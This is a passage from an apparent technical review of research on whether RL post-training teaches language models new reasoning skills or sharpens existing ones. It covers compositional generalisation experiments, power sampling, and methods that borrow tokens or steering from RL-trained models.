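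An example in the paper suggests that the starting model was closer to a solution than its score of 0% implies. When asked to detect one blue followed by three reds, it already planned a finite-state machine, a standard design in which each state records how much of the pattern has appeared so far. But it rejected the robot at the first symbol that did not fit, so it would accept only tapes that began with the pattern. After RL, the model's program instead returned to an earlier state and kept reading. RL corrected how the model applied a method it already had, so "a new strategy" would be too strong a description in this case, though one example cannot show what all the failures looked like.

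Partial credit was not enough on another family of puzzles, where the factory has to put new symbols at the front of the tape. The machines can add symbols only at the end, so a solution has to move all the original symbols behind the new ones. The share of tests passed rose a little during training, but no program passed them all.

Easier puzzles can sometimes replace partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the pattern-detection puzzles. The model mastered the final task almost completely after intermediate puzzles that required matching a tape to a more general pattern, but not after ones that required comparing binary numbers. To help, an easier training task therefore has to share a method with the target task.

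DELTA also tests what carries over to other tasks. In one group of tasks, the model writes a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. Each training scene had one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. After RL, the model solved 60% to 70% of scenes in several combinations of complications it had not trained on, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on scenes with special starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. Sun and colleagues think these scenes require a different kind of solution. But an exact simulator would also handle them, so the failure may partly reflect inaccurate programs.

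### Learning to combine known functions

The ball scenes had to combine things the model had practised, but nobody knows what the model had learned about simulation in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the component skills more tightly. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 functions that change a string, such as one that removes repeated neighbouring letters and one that puts quotation marks around each letter. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not guess what they did.

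In the first stage, the researchers taught the model the functions one at a time. They showed it a function's code, asked it to work out the output for a given string, and kept the correct solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on those solutions with the code removed, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they trained the model on single functions or on nested pairs such as func_15(func_16(x)), and tested it on functions they had left out of this stage.

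They also compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes many answers and then learns by next-token prediction from the correct ones. The table gives accuracy on the held-out functions.

| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
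| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. Before this training, the model's most common mistake on three nested functions was to ignore the nesting. Afterwards it no longer did this, and most of its remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

With five nested functions, the pass@k lead of a model trained with RL on single functions and pairs grew from about 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024. With one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as it did in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, where base models caught up. Yuan and colleagues suggest that those comparisons used tasks the starting models could already solve given enough attempts, so RL gave them little incentive to learn anything new.

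Some of what the model learned from the string problems transferred to Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines given integers to reach a target. A model with basic Countdown training solved 17% of puzzles with three integers. After RL on the string problems alone, it solved 35%. A model that had RL on the strings but no basic Countdown training failed completely, so the ability to combine skills helped only when the model had the basic skills Countdown requires.

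This is good evidence that RL can teach a model to solve longer problems than it practised. It is less clear that the ability to combine functions was new. The starting model could already solve many of the two-function problems given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reward. Llama's pretraining data also presumably contained a lot of code with nested function calls.

### A model whose whole training history is known

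In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed the uncertainty about pretraining by training a small model from scratch. Its only data came from an artificial grammar with 20 symbols, in which each symbol can expand into one or more strings. For example, "a" might expand into "bc" and "c" into "ae". The pretraining text consisted of long chains in which each step either expanded one symbol or contracted a string back into its symbol.

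The RL task was to reduce a long string to a single symbol, writing out every step within a limit of 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution that makes one contraction at a time fits within the limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each further level adds one more step. RL used difficulties 1 to 3, and the test went up to difficulty 5.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of the test problems at difficulty 1, 18.75% at difficulty 2, 6.25% at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

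It did this by learning shortcuts. Under the example rules above, "bae" contracts to "bc" and then to "a", but the RL-trained model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. It also learned to make several unrelated contractions at once. The pretraining text contained no steps of either kind. RL first made the model better at the steps it knew, and shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations. Shortcuts that merge a sequence of contractions overtook single contractions at around 12,500 iterations.

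The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it. Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while RL produced few. They attribute this to rejection fine-tuning copying everything in a successful answer, including wrong steps that did no harm. GRPO also uses failed answers, so it makes an invalid shortcut less likely if the shortcut appears more often in them than in successful answers to the same problem.

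Shortcuts still depended on the pretraining text, emerging reliably only if it often contained several contractions in a row. In a control experiment, the researchers made these sequences less common while keeping the overall share of contractions about the same, and shortcuts largely failed to appear. RL could merge steps that the model was used to performing one after another, but it did not build the same shortcuts from isolated steps.

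These results are the strongest evidence here that RL can produce a procedure absent from the training data. The base model's zero success rate is less impressive, because the model might have solved some of the hardest problems in the ordinary way if the length limit had been higher than 256 tokens. Each level also had only 16 test problems.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The researchers replaced the names of the logic gates with unfamiliar symbols, fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time, and then applied GRPO. They tested it on four levels of circuits that were too long to simplify gate by gate. The fine-tuned starting model rarely solved these in 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the respective levels in 16 attempts, using at least one valid shortcut each time.

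The model also learned a shortcut that neither stage of training had required. "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" always equals X, because the part in brackets is always false, and the model made this simplification correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. Qwen3's pretraining data almost certainly included Boolean algebra, so the model may have been applying old knowledge to the new symbols, a problem the grammar experiment does not have.

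### Experiments in which RL did not combine skills

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers as DELTA, gave a more negative result. The researchers used RL to train Qwen models on mathematics problems generated from templates, then tested three kinds of generalisation. RL clearly helped with harder versions of the training problems. It helped much less when a problem required two skills that the model had practised separately. For example, a model that had practised finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial might have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

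RL gave little or no improvement on problems that called for a different approach. In one example, the training problems involve counting the words of a given length that can be made from a few letters, which the model can do by listing the cases. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of three letters. Listing cases doesn't work for a general n, but the answer can be derived directly. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat one letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

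Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak result on combined skills to the lack of combined problems in the OMEGA training set. Their own model also failed to combine functions when RL covered only single ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern with operations on data structures. Training on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, did little for performance on sequences, such as an insertion followed by a deletion and another insertion. Training on sequences improved performance on both. This held for models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families when the sequences mixed insertions and deletions.

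This explanation does not cover *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), because its RL problems did require combining skills. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers, represented by arbitrary symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They then trained it with RL on chains of three to five such problems, in which each answer was used in the next problem. RL substantially improved performance on these chains if the fine-tuning data had included two-problem chains, but did not improve it if the data had included only separate problems.

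Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The table compares the set-ups.

| Study | Examples of combination before RL | Problems used in RL | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None added by the researchers | Pairs of functions | Improved, including longer nests |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, grammar | Chains of single steps | Difficulties 1 to 3 | Improved, including difficulties 4 and 5 |
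| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, first version | Two-part chains | Chains of three to five parts | Improved |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, second version | None added by the researchers | Chains of three to five parts | No improvement |
| Sun and colleagues, OMEGA | None added by the researchers | Separate skills | Limited improvement |

Yuan and colleagues started RL with the shortest combinations, which their model already solved some of the time. In the second version of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, the model had to start with chains of at least three parts, so it may have had almost no properly solved chains to learn from.

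The model would still have earned some rewards by guessing, because there are only 11 possible answers. A random guess is right about 9% of the time, so a group of eight guesses contains at least one success 53% of the time. But rewarding lucky guesses does not reinforce any particular way of working through the chain. This could explain the conflicting results, although the models also differed in size and in how narrowly the researchers had fine-tuned them. Running RL on two-part chains from the same starting model would test this directly.

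### How small improvements add up over many steps

A change that looks like sharpening at each step can look like a new capability over a whole task. If a task takes m steps and the model gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is

P(whole task) = sᵐ

With ten steps, increasing s from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the success rate from 2.8% to 35%. The next table also shows the results an evaluator would see with 128 attempts.

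| Steps in the task | One attempt, s = 0.7 | 128 attempts, s = 0.7 | One attempt, s = 0.9 | 128 attempts, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 97% | 35% | 100% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 99.6% |

In a pass@k comparison, the same change in the model would count as sharpening on the ten-step task and as a new capability on the thirty-step task. The weaker model nearly always solves the ten-step task within 128 attempts. It almost never solves the thirty-step task, while the stronger model almost always does.

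Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use this arithmetic to explain how RL can raise a success rate above zero. They invented four algebraic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube, and trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on problems that required a single operation. The test problems required two to five. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed 128 times, RL brought 22.6% to a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on those problems after training was about 60%.

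The other 77% of the failed problems stayed below the threshold. RL in this experiment never rewarded a multi-step solution, so better single steps must account for most of the gain. The result contrasts with Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where single-function training failed. Their model reached about 90% on single functions, so the formula predicts 81% on pairs and 73% on three functions, but the actual figures were below 25% and near zero. The model failed mainly because it ignored the nesting, which better single steps cannot fix. Wang and colleagues tested expressions that apply one operation repeatedly, and their models may already have been able to work through such expressions.

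People who argue about whether RL adds a "new capability" may therefore mean different things:

- **A newly reliable chain.** The model could already perform every step and put them in order, but it made too many errors to finish. The gains that Wang and colleagues report are mostly of this kind.
- **A new combination.** The model could perform the steps separately but did not put them together, even when each step was reliable. The nested functions and the grammar shortcuts fit this description.
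- **A new step.** The model lacked an operation or method that the solution needs.

*Select and Improve* distinguishes carrying out a chain of known steps more reliably from learning a new step, within one experiment. Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model to solve every problem backwards, by undoing the operations from last to first. This method works well when the problem gives the result and asks for the starting number. RL on problems with six to nine operations raised the model's accuracy on that type from 38.9% to 96.0%. If errors are independent and a problem has 7.5 operations on average, raising the accuracy of each operation from about 88% to 99.5% would be enough to explain the gain.

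On problems that ask for the result of the operations, which are easier to solve forwards, the same model's accuracy went from 11.9% to 11.6% during RL, close to the 9% expected from guessing. RL did not lead it to discover the forward method. A copy fine-tuned on a random mixture of both methods learned during RL to use the suitable one for each problem, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%.

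The evidence that RL can teach new steps is therefore the weakest. RL also failed or made little progress on the tape puzzles that required adding symbols at the front and on the OMEGA problems that called for a different approach. These results show that practising the old method is often not enough to find a new one, though RL might have succeeded with a longer run, a better reward or a larger model.

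### Predicting the result from the starting model

Qu argues that the question of whether RL creates new capabilities has no general answer, because the result depends on what the starting model can already do. The proposed framework uses two measurements for each problem. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by repeated sampling. The other is how well it performs the component steps when an evaluator gives it the right intermediate result and tells it which operation to carry out. Since one missing skill can block a solution, this second measurement is the success rate on the weakest step:

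c = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

where qⱼ is the chance of performing step j correctly by itself.

If the model scores high on both whole problems and their separate steps, RL should mainly make the solutions it already produces more common. If it can perform the steps but rarely produces a complete solution, it needs help combining them, perhaps from easier combinations, partial credit or a few worked examples. If it cannot perform the steps either, it probably needs more supervised training before RL. A model that solves whole problems but fails the separate steps may be using a different method from the one the evaluator assumed, or may have memorised the answers.

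Most of the conflicting results fit this scheme. In the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, the base models that caught up with their RL-trained versions could already produce complete solutions. The experiments with string functions and the grammar started with models that knew the steps but seldom or never completed the longest problems.

Qu's runs on strings of digits used two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The runs were part of a larger comparison that also varied how many mixed examples the models saw before RL. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's results on problems that mix the two operations.

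| Fine-tuning before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, never mixed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Both operations, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| First operation only, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 37.6% |

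A hundred mixed examples were enough for RL to start working, just as the two-part chains were in *Select and Improve*. RL then raised both pass@1 and pass@64, so it did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve within 64 attempts. With 300 examples, the model solved most problems before RL, and RL then raised pass@1 more than pass@64.

The last row fits the framework poorly. RL improved that model even though it had scored 0% when asked to perform only the second operation, which every test problem requires. It had learned to use the operation within a longer solution but not when a prompt asked for it separately. Testing steps in isolation can therefore miss a skill. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that measuring the steps improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions. The success rate on complete solutions before RL was the better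 guide, except for Gemma-3-1B, whose rare successes the held-out test had missed.

Earlier training can also change the effect of RL. Bansal and colleagues raised pass@k by applying RL directly to pretraining checkpoints, but, as Qu notes, RL tended to produce sharpening instead when the model was fine-tuned first. Many of the public RL-trained models in the debate over crossing curves were fine-tuned before RL, so their results may not carry over to RL applied directly to a base model.

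These controlled experiments all used fairly small models. Qu's models have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, the model in *Select and Improve* has 1.5 billion, the main DELTA model has 4 billion, the string-function model has 8 billion, and Wang and colleagues' largest has 12 billion. A larger model will probably know more component steps and perform them more reliably, so RL may have more steps to combine and there may be fewer problems that the starting model never solves.

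It is also harder to tell what RL has added to such a model. Ordinary mathematics and programming problems have many possible solutions, and nobody has a complete list of the steps a large model learned in pretraining. A dormant ability and a new combination of old ones can therefore produce the same scores. Tang and colleagues, for example, regard the abilities that RL unlocked in their trillion-parameter model as dormant.

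## How much of the gain from RL can be had without training the model?

If RL mostly makes a model's existing solutions more common, a better rule for choosing tokens should have much the same effect without changing the weights. A rule that uses only the base model's probabilities adds no knowledge, so any gain it produces was already within the base model's reach. If RL produces a larger gain than the rule does, the difference may be new capability, or the rule may be too crude to elicit everything the base model can do.

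### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which draws a whole answer x with probability

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α, with the sum running over all possible answers x′

where p(x) is the probability that the base model writes x, and α is a number above 1. They mostly used α = 4, so an answer that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

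Lowering the temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so separately for each token, without accounting for what comes after it. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary model adding 2 and 2. The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. It answers 4 in 95% of cases after planning and in 55% after guessing.

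| What the model writes | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, answers 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plans, answers 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses, answers 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guesses, answers 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Either route, answers 4 | 71% | 74% | 86% |

At the lower temperature, the first step depends on 0.4⁴ versus 0.6⁴, so the share of guesses grows from 60% to 84%. Power sampling compares the probabilities of complete answers instead. It favors planning and then answering 4 over either guessed answer, because guessing splits its 60% between two answers that are each less likely.

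The formula does not account for correctness, so if planning led to 5 in 95% of cases, power sampling would favour that wrong answer just as strongly. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows exactly how power sampling relates to RL. Ideal RL with a KL penalty multiplies p(x) by exp(reward/β). If the reward is β(α − 1) · log p(x), the product is p(x)^α. Power sampling therefore draws from the distribution that ideal RL would produce if it rewarded answers for being likely, and it helps only where more likely answers are more often right.

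### How the sampler rewrites a draft

Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain method that moves from one draft to the next and needs only the ratio of their probabilities. The sampler builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Write the next block at temperature 0.25.
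2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept the new draft with the probability given below. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, go on to the next block.

The probability of accepting a rewrite is

A = min{ 1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)] }

where q is the probability that the rewriting step produces a given draft. The q terms correct for the fact that this step proposes some drafts more often than others.

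In the example above, suppose the current draft is a guess of 4 and the rewrite is a plan followed by the answer 4. The ratio of the p terms is (0.38/0.33)⁴, or about 1.76, and the ratio of the q terms is 0.577/0.165, or about 3.5. Their product is about 6.1, so the sampler always accepts the rewrite. It accepts the opposite change 16% of the time. With enough rewrites, the drafts follow the power distribution, but ten per block may be far too few for a long text.

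The rewriting takes a lot of compute. For an answer of T tokens, with N rewrites per block of B tokens, the sampler generates about N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In Karan and Du's experiments, answers to MATH-500 averaged 679 tokens, which gives a factor of 8.84. For an answer at their limit of 3,072 tokens, the factor would be 40.

### Scores against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on MATH-500, HumanEval (Python programming) and GPQA Diamond (science). The GRPO models had been trained only on MATH problems.

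| Base model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
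| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain for the first model and 86% for the second. But lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra compute, recovered 67% and 54%. Power sampling's lead over GRPO on HumanEval is weak evidence about RL in general, since these models had no RL on code.

Majority voting needs no training or verifier either. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, a vote among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH-500, slightly above GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0%, below power sampling. Power sampling produces more varied answers than RL. When Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 MATH-500 problems, 62.5% of the answers from their version of power sampling were duplicates, compared with 83.3% for GRPO.

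Several groups have since made the method faster. Ji and colleagues replaced the rewriting with short trial continuations of each candidate, which cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's time per MATH-500 problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the rewriting but skipped every block in which the model was confident of each token. In the other blocks, it started rewrites just before an uncertain token and proposed five at once.

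Guo and colleagues measured speeds up to 12.6 times that of the original sampler on the same software. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report 75.8% on MATH-500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA, all above the original sampler's scores. These are the best scores among several settings, so they are somewhat inflated. When they repeated the comparison with eight random seeds, MATH-500 scores still improved at all but the highest skipping threshold, but there was no clear difference on HumanEval or GPQA.

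### Does the power distribution explain the improvement?

Talwar and colleagues argue that these samplers never get close to the power distribution. Two drafts of a long text can differ enormously in probability, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power widens the difference. The original sampler therefore accepts almost any rewrite that is more likely and rejects almost any that is less likely, so it moves towards likely text and then gets stuck. Another version, Power-SMC, extends many drafts in parallel and copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 drafts, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

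A cruder search did nearly as well as Power-SMC. Talwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 16 drafts at a low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. This variant of best-of-n scored 70.0% on MATH-500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

They also trained an adapter to match the power distribution much more closely. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the adapter beat every other method they tried, scoring 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, but on the base model it collapsed into very short answers. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the power distribution favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 10-token answer is about 13,000 times as likely as a particular 100-token one, and the fourth power raises that to about 3 × 10¹⁶. So on a base model, the method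 seems to work partly because the samplers don't match the power distribution closely.

The best value of α also differs from question to question. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to how well the model's own scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Rival explanations on one pair of models

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling and several other explanations on the same two models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without fine-tuning it first, and then tried to reproduce the gain by changing how the base model generates text. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling 16 answers per problem at temperature 0.6, with up to 8,192 tokens per answer. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

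Power sampling raised the MATH-500 score only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the RL model scored 84.4%. That is 18% of the gain from RL, far below the 86% and 87% in Karan and Du's results. One reason is that Karan and Du used sampling at temperature 1 as their baseline. With a baseline of temperature 0.25, their figures fall to 61% and 70%, so the models or the strength of the RL training must account for much of the difference. Power sampling made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it solved slightly fewer problems at least once in eight attempts than ordinary sampling did (400 against 408).

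Power sampling did not help on AIME. It scored 10.9% across the 120 problems, while a single greedy answer to each problem scored 11.7%. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a search for likely text may produce more of it when answers are long.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

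Zhang and colleagues then use the RL model to replace some of the base model's tokens during generation. At every step, they give both models the same text and compare each model's most likely next token. If the two differ, they use the RL model's token. Otherwise, they sample from the base model as usual.

The two models disagreed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer. Replacing only those tokens raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the RL gain (95% range 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the method recovered all of the gain for this pair and 87% to 89% for the Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B pairs.

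Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had found a similar pattern in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it, having the base model and each RL model predict every next token in text the RL model had written. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Inserting a small share of the RL model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gain from RL, and inserting a similar share of the base model's tokens into the RL model's answers removed it. Supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions.

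A replaced token also affects everything that follows it. Zhang and colleagues' mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. The base model wrote 96% of the text in the mixed answers, but the RL model's replacements kept changing the direction of the solution.

### The first word

All the mixed answers began with "Alright", as the RL model's answers usually do. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to begin with that word and gave it no other help.

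| How the answer was produced | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model after "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model with the RL model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The single word recovered 35% of the gain, and the later replacements added 5.2 points, or another 56%. The third row shows that the base model's own most likely token was much less useful than the RL model's, so the later replacements did more than stop the base model from sampling an unlikely token at an important moment.

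Wang and colleagues, who raised Olmo-3's score with a two-token opening, found a larger effect in Qwen3-14B. Starting its answers with "Alright" and a comma raised its MATH-500 score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RL-trained version. RL itself raised the probability of this opening from 4% to 58%. The two studies differed in model size, RL training problems and answer length, so it is unclear why the opening accounts for so much more of the gain in one than in the other.

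An opening such as "Okay" works by association with the text that followed it in training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for the last phase of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining and repeated that phase with 10 billion tokens. When they made the new model open with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on MATH-500. A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with the same opening, because it tended to start writing about chicken.

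### Why inserting "Wait" does not work

The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, and the base model only 0.3 times. If these pauses caused the improvement, a simple rule that adds them might improve the base model too. Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section right after a formula, and pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing the word whenever it was among the model's five most likely tokens lowered pass@1 to 6.3%, and forcing it after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3%.

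The helpful replacements were more varied. The researchers examined 38 correct mixed answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.1% were openings or pauses. In one answer, the RL model inserted "Wait" after a total of 809, and a check for double counting followed. A fixed rule inserts the same word even where there is nothing to check, which may interrupt reasoning that was going well.

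### How much information the borrowed tokens carry

Even a few tokens borrowed from the RL model can carry a lot of information, because they differ for each answer and the RL model determines both which tokens are replaced and what replaces them. "Alright" and the 26 bytes of a TinyLoRA update are the same for every problem, so neither can contain the solution to a particular one.

If interventions fell at random on 4% of positions, recording their positions would take roughly 0.24 bits per token, or 1,500 bits for an average answer, not counting the information in the replacement tokens themselves. An AIME answer takes only 10 bits, so the RL model's interventions could in principle encode the final answer many times over. There is no evidence that they do, but 202 of the 9,099 replacements changed a number.

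The base model's uncertainty largely indicates where RL will change its predictions. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as the base model's confidence in its first choice. Given one position where RL had greatly changed the prediction and one where it had not, the classifier ranked the first higher about 97% to 98% of the time. Choosing what to write at those positions is harder. Applying power sampling only at the positions the classifier picked out scored 9.8%, no better than the base model alone.

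So the 90.5% shows where the RL gain arises. It also shows that the base model can continue correctly once a stronger model has made certain choices, but not that the base model could have made those choices itself. The 35% from the opening word is the cleaner measure of unused ability in this experiment, because the RL model gave no help after the first token.

### Keeping the base model's variety

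The mixed method also did well with many attempts. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues drew 512 new samples per problem from each model and 256 from the mixture.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

By 256 attempts, the RL model had lost its lead over the base model, as in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, but the mixed method kept its lead. It was 6.1 points ahead of the RL model (95% range 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points ahead of the base model, though the second lead is less certain because its range runs from −0.3 to 10.7. Choosing one model at random to write each whole answer, with the RL model writing 92% of them, gave the same pass@1 as the mixed method but only 61.5% at 256 attempts.

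Some of these late successes will be luck, since uniform guessing would solve 23% of AIME problems within 256 attempts, and more varied answers produce more lucky guesses. But the base model gave the most varied answers of the three and still scored below the mixture, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The result suggests that a mixture can have most of RL's accuracy with less loss of coverage. However, it takes a lot of compute, because both models have to run at every step.

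### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, gave the trained model a narrower role. In their experiment, it could choose the kind of reasoning step to take next, but the base model wrote every token. They built this hybrid in three stages:

1. They trained a small network to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, based on the model's internal activity. A category might be checking a result or setting a subgoal.
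2. For each category, they found a steering vector, a pattern that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity.
3. They ran both models on the same text. Where their predicted next tokens differed, the trained model's activity determined the category, and the program added the matching vector to the base model.

They applied this to nine pairs of models. The next table shows five of the MATH-500 results and the share of the gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid recovered in each.

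| Base model | Trained model | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

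Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. They recovered 11% for the four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches new kinds. They acknowledge that recovery may also have been low for the distilled models because the vectors failed to capture what distillation changed.

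Control experiments on two of the RL pairs suggest that the timing of the steering and the choice of category both matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Steering towards a random category recovered 20% to 28%, and replacing the steering vectors with random ones made the base model worse. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the 32B model and lowered the smaller model's score.

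The trained model still supplies information throughout, though in a narrower form than whole tokens. It selects the positions and categories for steering, and the researchers tuned the steering vectors to reproduce its next tokens. The starting scores also look low. With greedy decoding and no steering, Venhoff and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 71.5% on GSM8K, while Kulkarni and colleagues measured it at 88.0%. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid reached 90.7%, so most of its 19-point gain could come from fixing a mismatch between the model and the prompt. Recovery was weaker on MATH-500 for the two larger RL pairs, at 50% and 60%, which suggests that choosing among a few kinds of step helps less on harder problems.

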